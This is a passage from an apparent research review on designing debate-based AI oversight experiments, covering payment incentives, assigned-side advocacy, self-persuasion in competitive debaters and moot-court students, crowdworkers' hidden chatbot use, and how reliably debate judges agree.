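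Ignoring the other side's arguments probably does less harm in a debate, where an opponent will raise them anyway, than in a single persuasive message. A dishonest consultant may even benefit from ignoring them.

Advocates who don't believe their assigned position could also choose worse arguments. *Beliefs influence argumentative essay writing* (Hart, Wolfe and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which people rated arguments for their own view as stronger than arguments against it. An advocate who finds every argument for the assigned side weak may struggle to pick the one that would convince someone else. In the paper's own experiment, 324 students read a text that supported or contradicted their beliefs about gun control, then wrote an essay explaining what they believed. Those who had read the opposing text were more likely to consider both sides, but they gave fewer reasons and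 less often stated a clear claim. All the students were defending their own views, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have argued for an assigned one.

Recent experiments give a more favourable picture of what people can do. In an *ideological Turing test*, a term the economist Bryan Caplan coined, people pretend to hold their opponents' view and pass if others can't tell they are pretending. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, recruited 1,200 people in Britain, 200 from each side of three divisive topics. These participants generally described views they disagreed with well, according to Petrova (2026) in *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility*. American partisans could do the same in an experiment described in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. Gamba, Romero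 and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 people defend their own or the opposite side in a debate or in writing, mainly to test whether this reduced hostility.

Passing such a test is easier than winning an argument, because the writer only has to repeat what the other side usually says, not answer objections or change anyone's mind. Still, if most people know the standard case for policies they oppose, disbelief is unlikely to be the main reason online workers lose to AI on such topics. Disbelief may matter more in debates about an unfamiliar story, where the advocate has to invent a case for the wrong answer.

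### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Even a well-argued case may have less effect if the audience knows it was assigned. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favoured a low award and saw messages that seemed to come from other group members, although the researchers had written them all in advance. In some groups, one member argued for a high award. The arguments were the same each time, but participants learned either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

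Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison with sincere dissent, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed. Their own experiment varied whether the group knew the devil's advocate's real opinion, and measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Sincere dissent worked better than every version of the devil's advocate.

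The words in the compensation case were the same, so the quality of the argument can't explain the different responses. A judge in an oversight debate knows that the experimenters assigned both sides, so any loss of credibility should affect both debaters about equally. A consultant has no opponent, and a judge who discounts everything the consultant argues will reject some correct answers as well as some false ones. But Nemeth and colleagues wanted dissent to make people think more widely, which is a different aim from leading a judge to the right answer.

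### When money improves performance

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that compared people who earned nothing, a little or a lot for doing well. Most often, the money made no difference to average performance. It helped most in tasks that called for attention and persistence, such as memorising lists or clerical work. In one study, participants tried to remember 28 checks that an auditor might look for. Those who could earn 10 cents per item, with $5 for each of the top five scorers, worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items instead of 9.8. When they only had to recognise the items on a list, the money barely helped (16.3 against 15.8).

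Money can also encourage people to try too hard. In another of the studies, participants predicted which students would win honours, with the help of a simple formula that was right 70 per cent of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66 per cent right, while paid participants tended to abandon it and got 63 per cent right. A debater with a large bonus at stake might similarly neglect a plain, decisive quotation in favour of a cleverer argument.

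Adding a small bonus usually mattered more than raising a small bonus to a large one. Camerer and Hogarth also argue that economists had given too little attention to skill, which people build slowly. They cite an estimate from auction experiments that one session of experience improved bidding about as much as multiplying the pay by ten. If advocacy is similar, a few practice debates would help more than any bonus researchers could afford. They concede that they only counted results and that small studies may have missed real effects, so pay probably made a difference more often than their tally suggests.

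Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested when bonuses work. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk 50 cents to find 20 spelling mistakes in an article. Workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average when offered another dollar for finding at least 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found. A five-cent bonus had little or no effect. Giving everyone the extra dollar unconditionally worked just as well as the conditional bonus, but cost $1.50 per worker instead of 97 cents.

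Bonuses also helped people spot differences between pictures, but not transcribe handwriting or heavily accented speech. In the tasks where bonuses helped, people who spent longer did better, and each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. In the transcription tasks, time made no clear difference. Workers already got 95 per cent of the handwritten words right, which left little room to improve. They got only 75 per cent of the spoken words right, but apparently couldn't do better by listening harder. Ho and colleagues call a task *effort-responsive* if more effort produces better work, and conclude that bonuses are worth offering only for such tasks.

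Earlier experiments had found that higher flat pay did not improve quality. In one by Mason and Watts, cited by Ho and colleagues, better-paid workers on Mechanical Turk completed more tasks but did not do them better. Ho's team suggests that flat pay helped in their experiment because workers didn't know how good their work had to be for the employer to accept it. When the researchers guaranteed acceptance to anyone who found a single mistake, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes. Freelance argument writers may also make an effort because they don't know what will be accepted, even when the bonus is tiny.

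### Paying people to argue against their own views

Social psychologists have often paid people different amounts to argue against their own opinions, mainly to see whether those opinions changed. In *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude*, Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967) found that higher pay produced less attitude change in people who felt free to refuse, and more in people who felt less free. This finding doesn't show whether higher pay improves the essays people write.

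*The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy* (1977) comes closer to measuring effort. Its two experiments recorded which arguments people chose to hear before playing a role that contradicted their own view. When people had time for only half of the material, they concentrated on arguments for the assigned side, but when they had time for all of it, they turned first to arguments for the side they believed. Higher pay did not change either pattern. Limiting advocates' time may be an easier way to make them prepare the assigned case than paying them more, though choosing relevant material is only the first step in writing a good argument.

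A bonus may make a speaker less convincing. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment in which 243 people each watched a video pitch for a cause and could donate some of an extra $3. They gave less when the person in the video had received an incentive to persuade, although they did not know that anyone might have been paid. In a second experiment, viewers also rated speakers with an incentive as less sincere. Readers of written arguments can't see the speaker's face or hear their voice, so bonuses may do less harm in text debates than on video.

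### What each payment scheme rewards

Researchers mostly pay advocates in four ways, and often combine them.

| Payment | How an advocate earns more | Likely problem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat or hourly pay | Working more hours or getting hired again | Doing just enough | Michael and colleagues' judges |
| Pay per item | Finishing more items | Rushing | Parrish and colleagues' base pay per text |
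| Bonus per judge convinced | Winning more votes | Neglecting votes that take long to win | Parrish and colleagues' bonuses |
| Prizes for the top few | Beating other advocates | Giving up or taking wild risks | Liu and colleagues' bonuses |

A wider review that Camerer and Hogarth cite found little systematic difference between flat pay, pay per item, quotas and tournaments. But the pay scheme may matter more for people who write arguments, because they can often save a lot of time by settling for a mediocre one.

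Suppose that five judges read each argument and the writer earns 50 cents for each judge convinced. A quick argument takes 3 minutes and convinces 40 per cent of judges. A careful one takes 10 minutes and convinces 55 per cent. The expected bonuses are:

Quick: 5 × 0.40 × $0.50 = $1.00, or 33 cents a minute

Careful: 5 × 0.55 × $0.50 = $1.38, or 14 cents a minute

A writer who can always start another argument earns more by writing quick ones. A bigger bonus would not change this, because it would raise the earnings from quick and careful arguments in the same proportion. A careful argument takes three and a third times as long, so to pay equally well it would have to convince 133 per cent of the judges, which is impossible. Adding a fixed payment per argument would make rushing even more profitable.

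The size of the bonus does matter if the researchers limit the number of arguments. The writer then has to decide whether the extra seven minutes are worth an extra 37.5 cents, or $3.21 an hour. In general, the careful argument pays if

*nb*(*p*₂ − *p*₁) > *v*(*t*₂ − *t*₁),

where *n* is the number of judges, *b* the bonus, *p*₁ and *p*₂ the shares of judges that the quick and careful arguments convince, *t*₁ and *t*₂ the times they take, and *v* the value of the writer's time. For someone who could earn $18 an hour elsewhere, seven minutes are worth $2.10, so the bonus would have to exceed $2.80 per judge. Hourly pay avoids the problem because the writer loses nothing by taking longer, though it gives no direct reward for convincing anyone.

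Paying writers a bonus for each judge they convince may also improve their arguments, even if they spend no more time on them, because they have to think about how other people will respond. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, which compared several schemes on Mechanical Turk, reports that workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers.

Prizes mainly motivate people who think they are close to winning one. In the spelling experiment, offering workers a bonus only if they found every mistake that others had found produced no significant improvement, perhaps because some thought the bonus was out of reach. Liu and colleagues gave £10 prizes to 50 of their 354 persuaders, on top of the £5 that everyone received. The average persuader had a 14 per cent chance of winning, which was worth £1.41 on average. Someone who could raise that chance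 to 20 per cent with an extra half hour of effort would have gained about 60 pence on average.

Many of these persuaders seem to have done very little. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, although quiz takers had to spend at least two minutes on each question. One persuader, who had to convince a quiz taker that New Zealand lies south-east of Australia, wrote that "new Zealand sounds better". Others were more inventive. One claimed that Darwin's ship, the *Beagle*, was called the *Terrier*, after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. The bonus for persuading made the comparison fairer than it would have been with no reward, but it does not show that people tried their hardest.

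### Paid writers who use AI

Any scheme that rewards speed also gives writers a reason to use a chatbot. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke data and an automatic classifier to estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model.

A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the figure at about 30 per cent when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Chatbots are now better and far more familiar, so the share may well be higher today, especially for tasks that suit them, such as writing a short argument.

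In a persuasion experiment, hidden AI use makes AI's lead over people look too small. If a share *s* of the "human" messages come from a model as persuasive as the one the researchers are testing, the measured lead is

(1 − *s*) × the true lead.

With *s* at 30 per cent, a true lead of 8 points would appear as 5.6 points, and at 15 per cent as 6.8. Lazy human writing would make the lead appear larger than it is. The two errors could partly cancel out, and neither would be visible in the average result.

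Preventing AI use can also make the human work worse. In the follow-up, when workers were asked not to use AI, their summaries contained fewer of the important keywords. Some of that loss is to be expected when people work unaided, but technical barriers can also hold back honest writers, as Hackenburg and colleagues' block on pasting may have done. It might be better to record how people write and let them paste from their own notes after a check.

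Liu and colleagues told participants that anyone who used AI tools or searched the web would be excluded. At the end, 51 per cent of the quiz takers who gave an opinion about their human partner thought that partner was an AI. This is weak evidence of cheating, because people who can't tell will guess, and chatbots seldom write just 14 words. Cheating with AI is mostly not a concern for Parrish and colleagues' experiments, which came out before ChatGPT.

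AI text is also a problem in training data. The follow-up found that summaries written with AI were good but very similar to each other. A debater model trained on such text would partly imitate another model, and would learn from a narrower range of arguments than one would expect from the number of writers.

### From simple tasks to long debates

Most of the evidence on pay comes from tasks that take minutes and have an easily measured result. Ho and colleagues' picture task took less than nine minutes on average. Camerer and Hogarth describe a separate review of 47 studies, 41 of which measured how much people produced and six how well they did it. Pay usually increased the amount but had little effect on quality. The same review found that pay had a smaller effect in simple laboratory experiments than in realistic simulations and real workplaces, so people in a long, serious debate might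 respond to money more than these tasks suggest.

Higher pay probably improves some parts of an advocate's work more than others. Searching a 5,000-word story for the decisive passage is much like proofreading, so a large enough bonus should help. Inventing a false account that survives questioning is closer to solving a puzzle, and the wider review of payment schemes found essentially no benefit from pay in problem-solving tasks. Higher pay might therefore help honest debaters more than dishonest ones, especially since Michael and colleagues found that honest debaters who lost had often left useful evidence unused. But dishonest debaters also have to search for misleading quotations, and none of these experiments tested whether pay helps honest debaters more.

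A debater's extra effort can cancel out the other side's, as it does in the contest model when both bonuses rise together. Experiments on individual workers, such as proofreaders, can't show this because the workers have no opponent. These experiments also can't show how people will behave over several months, when regular feedback and pride in winning may matter more than the fee.

Researchers could test how much advocacy improves with effort by using a check that Ho and colleagues recommend for other tasks. They would pay a small group a flat fee, record how long each person spends on an argument, and see whether the arguments that took longer convince more judges. Assigning time limits at random would be a better test, since slow writers may differ from fast ones in other ways. If extra time didn't help, larger bonuses probably wouldn't either, and the money would be better spent on training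 or hiring more skilled advocates.

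## Competitive debate as evidence on assigned sides

Competitive debaters spend years defending positions they did not choose, most of them without pay. Tournaments therefore show how people argue assigned sides after extensive practice. Economists have also used tournaments to measure how defending a side changes what the advocate believes. Michael et al. and Hackenburg et al. both recruited people with this training.

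### How a tournament works

Most large international university tournaments use the British Parliamentary format. Two teams of two speak for the motion (the government or proposition) and two teams speak against it (the opposition). The organisers assign sides and speaking order at random and announce the motion 15 minutes before the debate. Teams are not allowed to research it.

Each speaker has a fixed role. The first government speaker defines the motion and sets out a case. The first opposition speaker attacks that case and offers a rival one. Their partners then rebut the other side and rebuild their own team's case. Each closing team must add something new without contradicting the opening team on its side, even though the two teams are also competing. Speeches last about seven minutes, and opponents can interrupt with short questions or objections.

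A panel of judges then ranks the four teams. First place earns three points, second two, third one and last none, so a team's points equal the number of teams it beat. The judges also give each speaker a mark. Teams get new opponents and a new draw for sides in every preliminary round. Many weekend tournaments have five of these rounds, and the European championship has nine. The best teams then advance to knockout rounds.

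This system gives debaters good reasons to argue well for whichever side they draw. They practise often, face opponents who want to expose every weak point, and hear from the judges what went wrong. Organisers usually publish the results by name, so a poor performance does some harm to a debater's reputation. Debaters also know what the judges are looking for. The world university championship publishes a manual on how to evaluate debates, and WUDC (2023) points out that this guidance also determines how debaters ought to argue.

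But judges reward persuasion, and the motions have no agreed correct answer. Speakers have 15 minutes to prepare and can't do research. A fluent speaker with a half-remembered statistic can do well because nobody in the room can check it. Presentation matters too. In a 2014 article on narrative in Monash Debating Review, a journal for debaters, Andrew Gaulke cites an experienced debater, Tim Sonnreich, who says that teams who speak English as a second language often make much the same arguments as other teams but lose because of how they present them.

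Some American formats also encourage very fast speaking, because judges may treat an unanswered argument as conceded. A debater can then win by making more points than the opponent has time to answer. In an oversight debate, this tactic would help a dishonest advocate keep the judge from noticing the decisive passage. It might also work on ordinary audiences, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate.

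### Debaters who convince themselves

Debate organisers assign sides at random, so any average difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment or from chance. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (*Self-Persuasion*, 2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022) used this random assignment to test whether debaters come to believe the case they have to make. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The debaters averaged more than two years' experience. They answered questions before the tournament, after the 15 minutes of preparation, and after each debate but before the judges announced the result.

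The surveys measured three things. The first was factual belief. For example, on a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, debaters gave the probability that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. A high probability would help the proposition. The second was confidence in the side's case, measured as the probability that the proposition would win most of the other debates on the same motion. Excluding the debater's own debate separated this from confidence in their own ability. The third was a donation of up to €10, which debaters divided between a neutral charity and one that favoured a side of the motion.

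Debaters could win a prize for accurate answers to the first two kinds of question. If a debater gave a statement a probability of *r* per cent, the chance of winning was

1 − (*R* − *r*/100)²,

where *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Someone who thinks a statement is 70 per cent likely to be true has a 79 per cent chance of winning by answering 70, but only a 70 per cent chance by answering 100. Debaters therefore had a financial reason to report what they really believed.

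The table shows how much further the proposition's debaters leaned towards the proposition than the opposition's debaters did.

| Measure | Scale | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual belief | 0 to 100 | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the case | 0 to 100 | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation | Nine steps | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

All of these gaps are statistically significant except the pre-debate donation gap. The first two pre-debate gaps are each about a quarter of a standard deviation. Fifteen minutes of preparation without an opponent or audience was enough to produce them.

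An hour of hearing the other side did not clearly close the gaps, and none of the changes during the debate was significant. The experiment had a reasonable chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual beliefs, but could have missed a smaller change. The researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the online tournaments, where the gap had already been larger than average, so the larger gap after the debate does not show that confidence became more polarised.

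The debaters had listened to the other side, since they could name an average of 3.5 arguments for it after the debate, up from 2.8 before. The gap in factual beliefs between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters also shrank, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that political differences shrank because the debate did not reinforce them, whereas every debater had spent the hour defending the assigned side.

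At the online tournaments, the researchers repeated the factual questions on the second day. The gap was still about 80 per cent as large as straight after the debates, although everyone had since debated at least one other subject. Nobody followed the debaters for longer.

### Ten times the reward for accuracy

At the online tournaments, some questions had a €5 prize and others a €50 prize. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence was 9.0 points with the small prize and 5.0 with the large one, but this difference was not significant.

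This result is weaker evidence of stubborn belief than the tenfold increase in the prize suggests. The margin of error on the change in factual beliefs is about 6 points, so the larger prize could have removed a good part of the gap without the experiment detecting it. Bias also cost the debaters little money. Judges at the same tournaments, who had no side to defend, had a 69.3 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 65.3 per cent for debaters answering €50 questions, so arguing a side cost the debaters about €2 per question in expected winnings. The actual incentive was even smaller, because the researchers paid out on only a few randomly chosen answers.

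The effects are also much smaller than those in laboratory experiments, some of which asked people to take a side in a fictitious lawsuit. The laboratory effects averaged 0.87 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 across the three measures at the tournaments. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked topics that leave a lot of room for bias, and that journals may prefer to publish large effects. The tournament effects did vary by topic. On a motion about using private military companies against terrorism, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average.

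### What an advocate's beliefs can tell experimenters

An advocate who began with no opinion, or with the opposite one, may partly believe the assigned position by the end. Researchers who want to know what advocates think of a question should ask before assigning sides, because a later answer partly reflects the assignment. For example, if a consultant calls an answer plausible after defending it for an hour, that is poor evidence that the question was ambiguous.

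If researchers can only ask afterwards, they should ask both debaters. In the online tournaments, the judges' average factual belief fell between the two sides' averages, and Schwardmann and colleagues conclude that both sides moved by about the same amount, so averaging the two debaters' answers should remove most of the bias. A consultancy has only one advocate, so researchers would need to compare consultants who defended different answers to the same question.

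Self-persuasion may also help explain why honest debaters in Michael and colleagues' pilot debates were too confident and stopped too early, since tournament debaters overrated their side's chances even in debates where they were not speaking. The pilot debaters may instead have forgotten how little the judge knew.

The effect is probably smaller in debates about a story. Tournament organisers choose motions with reasonable arguments on both sides, whereas a debater who has read the whole story usually knows which answer is right.

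### Does conviction make for better arguments?

American college tournaments came to require each team to argue both for and against the year's topic, and in the 1950s critics objected that students should not publicly defend what they did not believe. Defenders replied that everyone knew the sides were assigned, and that people understand an issue better after arguing both sides. Greene and Hicks reopened the dispute in 2005, arguing that the practice trains students to separate what they say from what they believe, and that educators had come to treat this detachment as a virtue in a citizen.

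The tournament experiments suggest that the separation is incomplete, since debaters' views drift towards the side they are assigned. Experience seems to reduce the drift in factual beliefs, though experienced debaters apparently still overrate their assigned case. Among debaters with more than the median experience, the gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points, compared with 10 among the rest. The gap in confidence was about 6 points in both groups.

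Conviction made little difference to how well the debaters argued. Those whose beliefs before the tournament favoured the side they later drew received slightly higher marks, but a difference of one standard deviation in belief went with a rise of only about 0.03 in the performance score, which was not significant at the usual level. Wolfe and Britt's students, by contrast, wrote noticeably worse essays when they defended the unpopular side. Practice may have taught the debaters to argue without conviction. The comparison is rough, though, because agreeing with a fact that helps one's side is different from believing in a policy.

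If the result holds, researchers who hire experienced debaters need not worry much about matching them to answers they believe. The result is weaker evidence about dishonesty, because defending a contestable policy does not require a debater to hide a passage that proves the other side right.

### Side, judge and skill

A team may win a single debate because of the side it drew, the judges it faced or how well it argued. Published tournament results give some idea of how much each matters.

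According to WUDC's *Motion Statistics*, government teams averaged 1.26 points and opposition teams 1.74 in the first round of the 2023 world championship, which debated whether leaving a player out of the World Cup finals squad was in the team's interest. A team earns one point for each team it beats. Government teams earned an average of 0.5 points against the other team on their own side and the remaining 0.76 against their two opponents, so they beat each opponent 38 per cent of the time. If the side had made no difference, a gap this large would have occurred by chance in about three rounds in a thousand.

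Speaking position mattered even more than side in that round. The opening opposition averaged 2.22 points, while the other three positions each averaged between 1.19 and 1.33. In the second round, on whether people should see the quality of art as subjective, government teams beat opposition teams 57 per cent of the time. ABP's *Motion Statistics*, from an Asian championship in 2020, shows opposition teams beating government teams about 55 per cent of the time in each of the first two rounds. The second-round result and both ABP results could be chance.

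Some of the advantage may come from the format. *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges*, by Eric Barnes and Matthew McPartlon in the same 2014 volume of Monash Debating Review, found that opening government teams tended to do worst and closing opposition teams best. This held in seven years of results from an elite American tournament and at the 2014 world championship. People who had never seen a competitive debate showed the same preferences more strongly, so the bias is not just a custom among debaters. The government's right to define the motion evidently did not make up for having to speak first.

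Barnes and McPartlon mainly set out to measure how far judges agree. At the 2014 elite tournament, they added panels of inexperienced judges to the usual expert panels in 20 debates. Each judge ranked the four teams in writing before any discussion. Four teams form six pairs, and two experts on the same panel disagreed on about two of those pairs on average, so they agreed on which of two teams was better 67 per cent of the time. Inexperienced judges agreed 64 per cent of the time, and random rankings would agree 50 per cent of the time. The difference between experts and inexperienced judges was not significant, and no expert panel began in complete agreement.

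Suppose that every judge has the same chance *a* of picking the team that most judges of this kind would prefer, and that their errors are independent. Two judges then agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Setting this to 0.67 gives *a* = 0.79. A single expert would depart from the general view on about one comparison in five. A majority of three would do so about one time in nine, because

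*a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*) = 0.89.

Close debates will produce more disagreement than this, and one-sided debates will produce less. The general view may also be wrong, and policy debates have no known correct answer to check it against.

Changing the judges could change who won the tournament. The expert panels sent four teams to the final. The inexperienced panels would have kept the top team and ranked another of the four fourth, but they would have ranked the other two eighth and ninth. After discussion, however, the two kinds of panel disagreed slightly less than experts on the same panel had before discussion, so inexperience seems to have mattered less than ordinary differences between judges.

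Judges also respond to who is speaking. In Emma Pierson's analysis of 35,062 speaker scores from 14 championships (Monash Debating Review, 2013), men scored an average of 1.2 points more per round than women. Differences in experience explained only part of the gap. Among the 17 judges who worked at both the European and world championships of 2013, those who favoured one gender at one championship tended to favour the same gender at the other. Falkenstien's *Rooting for the Home Team* reports that judges favour teams from their own country, and *The "dirty slate"*, a 2005 Texas Tech University thesis, found signs of political bias.

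Skill is the hardest of the three to measure. In Pierson's data, each extra year of experience was associated with about 1.8 more points per speech, which is about 1.5 times the gender gap. Practice may not have caused the whole increase, since people who do well are probably more likely to keep competing.

A trial of Elo ratings by Ashish Kumar, Michael Goekjian and Richard Coates, also in the 2014 volume, allows a rough comparison between the effects of skill and side. Every team at that year's European championship started on 1,500 points, and the best had 1,779 after the preliminary rounds. By the Elo formula, that team would beat an average one 83 per cent of the time, a much larger advantage than any side had in the four rounds above. But the top team was probably lucky as well as skilled, so its rating exaggerates its skill. The ratings had also not settled, as one team rose from joint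 12th to first during the knockout rounds.

Neither Pierson nor Kumar and colleagues calculated how well a debater's results at one tournament predict results at the next. That figure would show how much of a high score reflects lasting skill. Without it, the safest reading is that one debate is weak evidence of either team's skill, since another judge would often have ranked them differently. Over many debates with changing sides and judges, the effects of side and judge should partly average out, so overall results should reflect skill better.

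### What oversight experiments could copy

The best-supported practice is to have several judges decide independently. The world schools championship already does this, with three judges who have one vote each (WSDC, *Judges Academy Beginner Session 1*). The agreement figures suggest that using three judges would remove about half of the departures from the general view. The judges don't need to be debating experts, but experimenters should record each verdict before any discussion, as Barnes and McPartlon did. Otherwise the experimenters can't tell whether the judges agreed independently or followed the most confident judge.

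Rotating the sides also has good support, because one side's advantage can be large and varies by question. Each advocate should defend correct and incorrect answers equally often. Experimenters should compare advocates only with others who had the same kind of assignment, as Michael and colleagues did by keeping separate leaderboards for honest and dishonest debaters.

Gemma Buckley and Josh Taylor have proposed that judges in tournament debating reward the team that was most convincing given how hard its side was to defend. This is a sensible way to rate an advocate's skill, but it would ruin an oversight experiment if it affected the verdict, because a judge who makes allowances for a difficult case would give extra credit to lies.

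Hiding the advocates' identities is cheap, and the evidence of bias over gender and nationality makes it worthwhile. Written debates mostly achieve this already.

Long practice plausibly improves debating, but the evidence is that more experienced debaters get higher marks, which partly reflects who stays in debating. No tournament data separate the effect of practice from that of feedback, rivalry or reputation. Hackenburg and colleagues' elite debaters gained little from eight more hours of coaching, so any large benefit probably comes earlier. Researchers could test this by giving some novices several weeks of practice debates and others none, then having judges hear both groups without knowing who had practised.

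Experimenters should not copy the rule that gives debaters 15 minutes to prepare and bars research. It suits a contest of quick thinking, but in an oversight debate an honest advocate needs time to find the passage that settles the question, and a dishonest one needs time to prepare a lie plausible enough to make the test useful.

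## Moot court and appointed lawyers

In a *moot court*, law students argue an assigned side of an invented appeal before people acting as judges. They get far longer to prepare than tournament debaters do. According to Kammerer's *Undergraduate Moot Court Student Expectations and Perspectives*, moots are common in American law schools and are spreading to undergraduate programs and high schools. The case in Wabash College's *2023 Fall Moot Court Participant Guide* concerns a fictional state that can fine social media companies for banning political candidates. One side represents the state's officials, and the other the trade association that sued them.

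Real courts also assign a lawyer when a defendant can't afford one. Some American courts choose the lawyer at random or nearly so, which lets economists compare lawyers whose cases were, on average, equally difficult.

### Students who come to believe their case

*Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (Eigen and Listokin, 2012) surveyed students at the end of moot court competitions at four American law schools. The students tended to think the law favoured their assigned side. More overconfident students also tended to be poorer advocates, although this doesn't show that overconfidence made them argue badly.

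The typical student in that study had spent more than 30 hours on the case, but *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) found that the bias can arise in much less time. In a classroom exercise, 391 law students argued an insider-trading case in groups of three, one for the government, one for the defendant and one as judge. Most had no more than 40 minutes between learning their role and predicting how the Supreme Court would rule. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's. The judges fell in between.

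In two of the six semesters, a random half of the students first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect. A more demanding exercise may work better. Spamann cites a 1997 experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which the bias disappeared when people wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Oversight researchers could ask debaters to do the same before deciding whether they have said enough.

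Spamann's students earned nothing for a correct prediction, but those in *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) could earn €5. Engel and Glöckner gave 149 students in Bonn the evidence against an employee accused of stealing from a company safe. Each student played an intern for the prosecution or the defence and spent 20 minutes outlining that side's case. The students then predicted what a real German court had decided on the same evidence. Of the prosecution's interns, 64 per cent predicted a conviction, compared with 50 per cent of the defence's.

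A second experiment, with 92 students, raised the prize to €100, and the gap was 56 to 40 per cent. But the researchers paid it in only one case out of ten, so a correct answer was worth €10 on average, just twice as much as before. In a third experiment, an accurate prediction would have helped the students negotiate for their own side. The gap was 9 points, but only 29 students took part. None of these gaps is convincing alone, but pooling the first two gives a gap of about 15 points, with a margin of error of about 12.

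Engel and Glöckner also asked the students to rate the strength of each type of evidence before and after the task. The students mostly marked down whatever hurt their side. On a 1,000-point scale, the prosecution's interns lowered their ratings of the evidence for innocence by 125 points, while their ratings of the evidence for guilt barely changed. Which documents the students chose to reread did not explain the bias. An honest debater who underrates the opponent's best quotation may leave it unanswered, as some losing debaters did in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

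Moot courts would be useful for studying what makes a good advocate if their scores were reliable. In *Judging*, Kritchevsky calls judging the missing piece of the moot court puzzle. Published figures on how often moot judges agree are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from competitive debating, where expert judges often disagree.

### Searching harder when the evidence is bad

In a moot, both sides are given the same facts, but in a real dispute the advocates have to look for them. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, had 104 first-year law students investigate a tavern stabbing in which the only question was whether the defendant had acted in self-defence. The students bought facts with points, and each fact cost more than the last. They expected the points they kept to be worth money.

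Half of the students were partisans, who represented one of the two men and expected to earn more if he won. The other half had to help the judge reach a fair decision and gained nothing from the verdict. The researchers controlled which facts the students found, so that 25, 50 or 75 per cent of them favoured a given side.

| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Facts bought by partisans | Facts bought by neutral students |
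|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Partisans searched harder than neutral students when the evidence was against them, but not in general.

When two partisans faced each other, the one with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average and the one with the stronger case bought 17. Suppose that each showed the judge only the helpful ones. The weaker side would have 25 per cent of 27.5, or 6.9 facts, and the stronger side 75 per cent of 17, or 12.8. The weaker side would therefore supply

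6.9 / (6.9 + 12.8) = 35 per cent

of what the judge saw, although only 25 per cent of the available facts favoured it. The actual figure was about 36 per cent. Pairs of neutral students passed on the original 25–75 balance almost unchanged.

The contest model instead predicts that two advocates with equal rewards make equal efforts, whichever has the better case. Most groups had only eight students, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the pattern is plausible and would help explain why Michael and colleagues' dishonest debaters often took longer over their speeches. If the dishonest side usually searches harder, judges will see a closer contest than the full text would support. Michael and colleagues limited how much debaters could quote, which stops the weaker side from simply showing more evidence, but a longer search may still turn up a more misleading passage.

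Lind and colleagues point out that this distortion can also be useful. The first facts an investigator finds may be unrepresentative, and the side they hurt has a reason to keep looking. But if those facts are representative, the extra search makes the better side look weaker than it is.

Partisan pairs did not show the judge more facts in total than neutral pairs did. This fits poorly with Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that partisans are easier to motivate, since the neutral students gave up points for every fact and had nothing to gain from the verdict. Perhaps they wanted to do the task properly, but that might not be enough to motivate a neutral investigator facing weeks of dull work.

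### How much the lawyer matters

The public defender's office in Las Vegas assigned most serious criminal cases at random among its salaried lawyers, who represent people who can't afford their own. In *The Luck of the Draw*, Abrams and Yoon (2007) compared 76 of these lawyers over 11,866 cases. Overall, 39 per cent of defendants went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability than for clients of one at the 10th.

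Luck may account for part of that gap, because each lawyer had only about 156 cases. Abrams and Yoon's F statistic of 2.5 implies that chance produced about 40 per cent of the variance between lawyers. If the 14 points are a raw difference, the true gap is nearer 11. Michael and colleagues' whole experiment contained 154 human debates, about as many as one Las Vegas lawyer had cases. An oversight experiment would need to be much larger to rank its debaters with any confidence.

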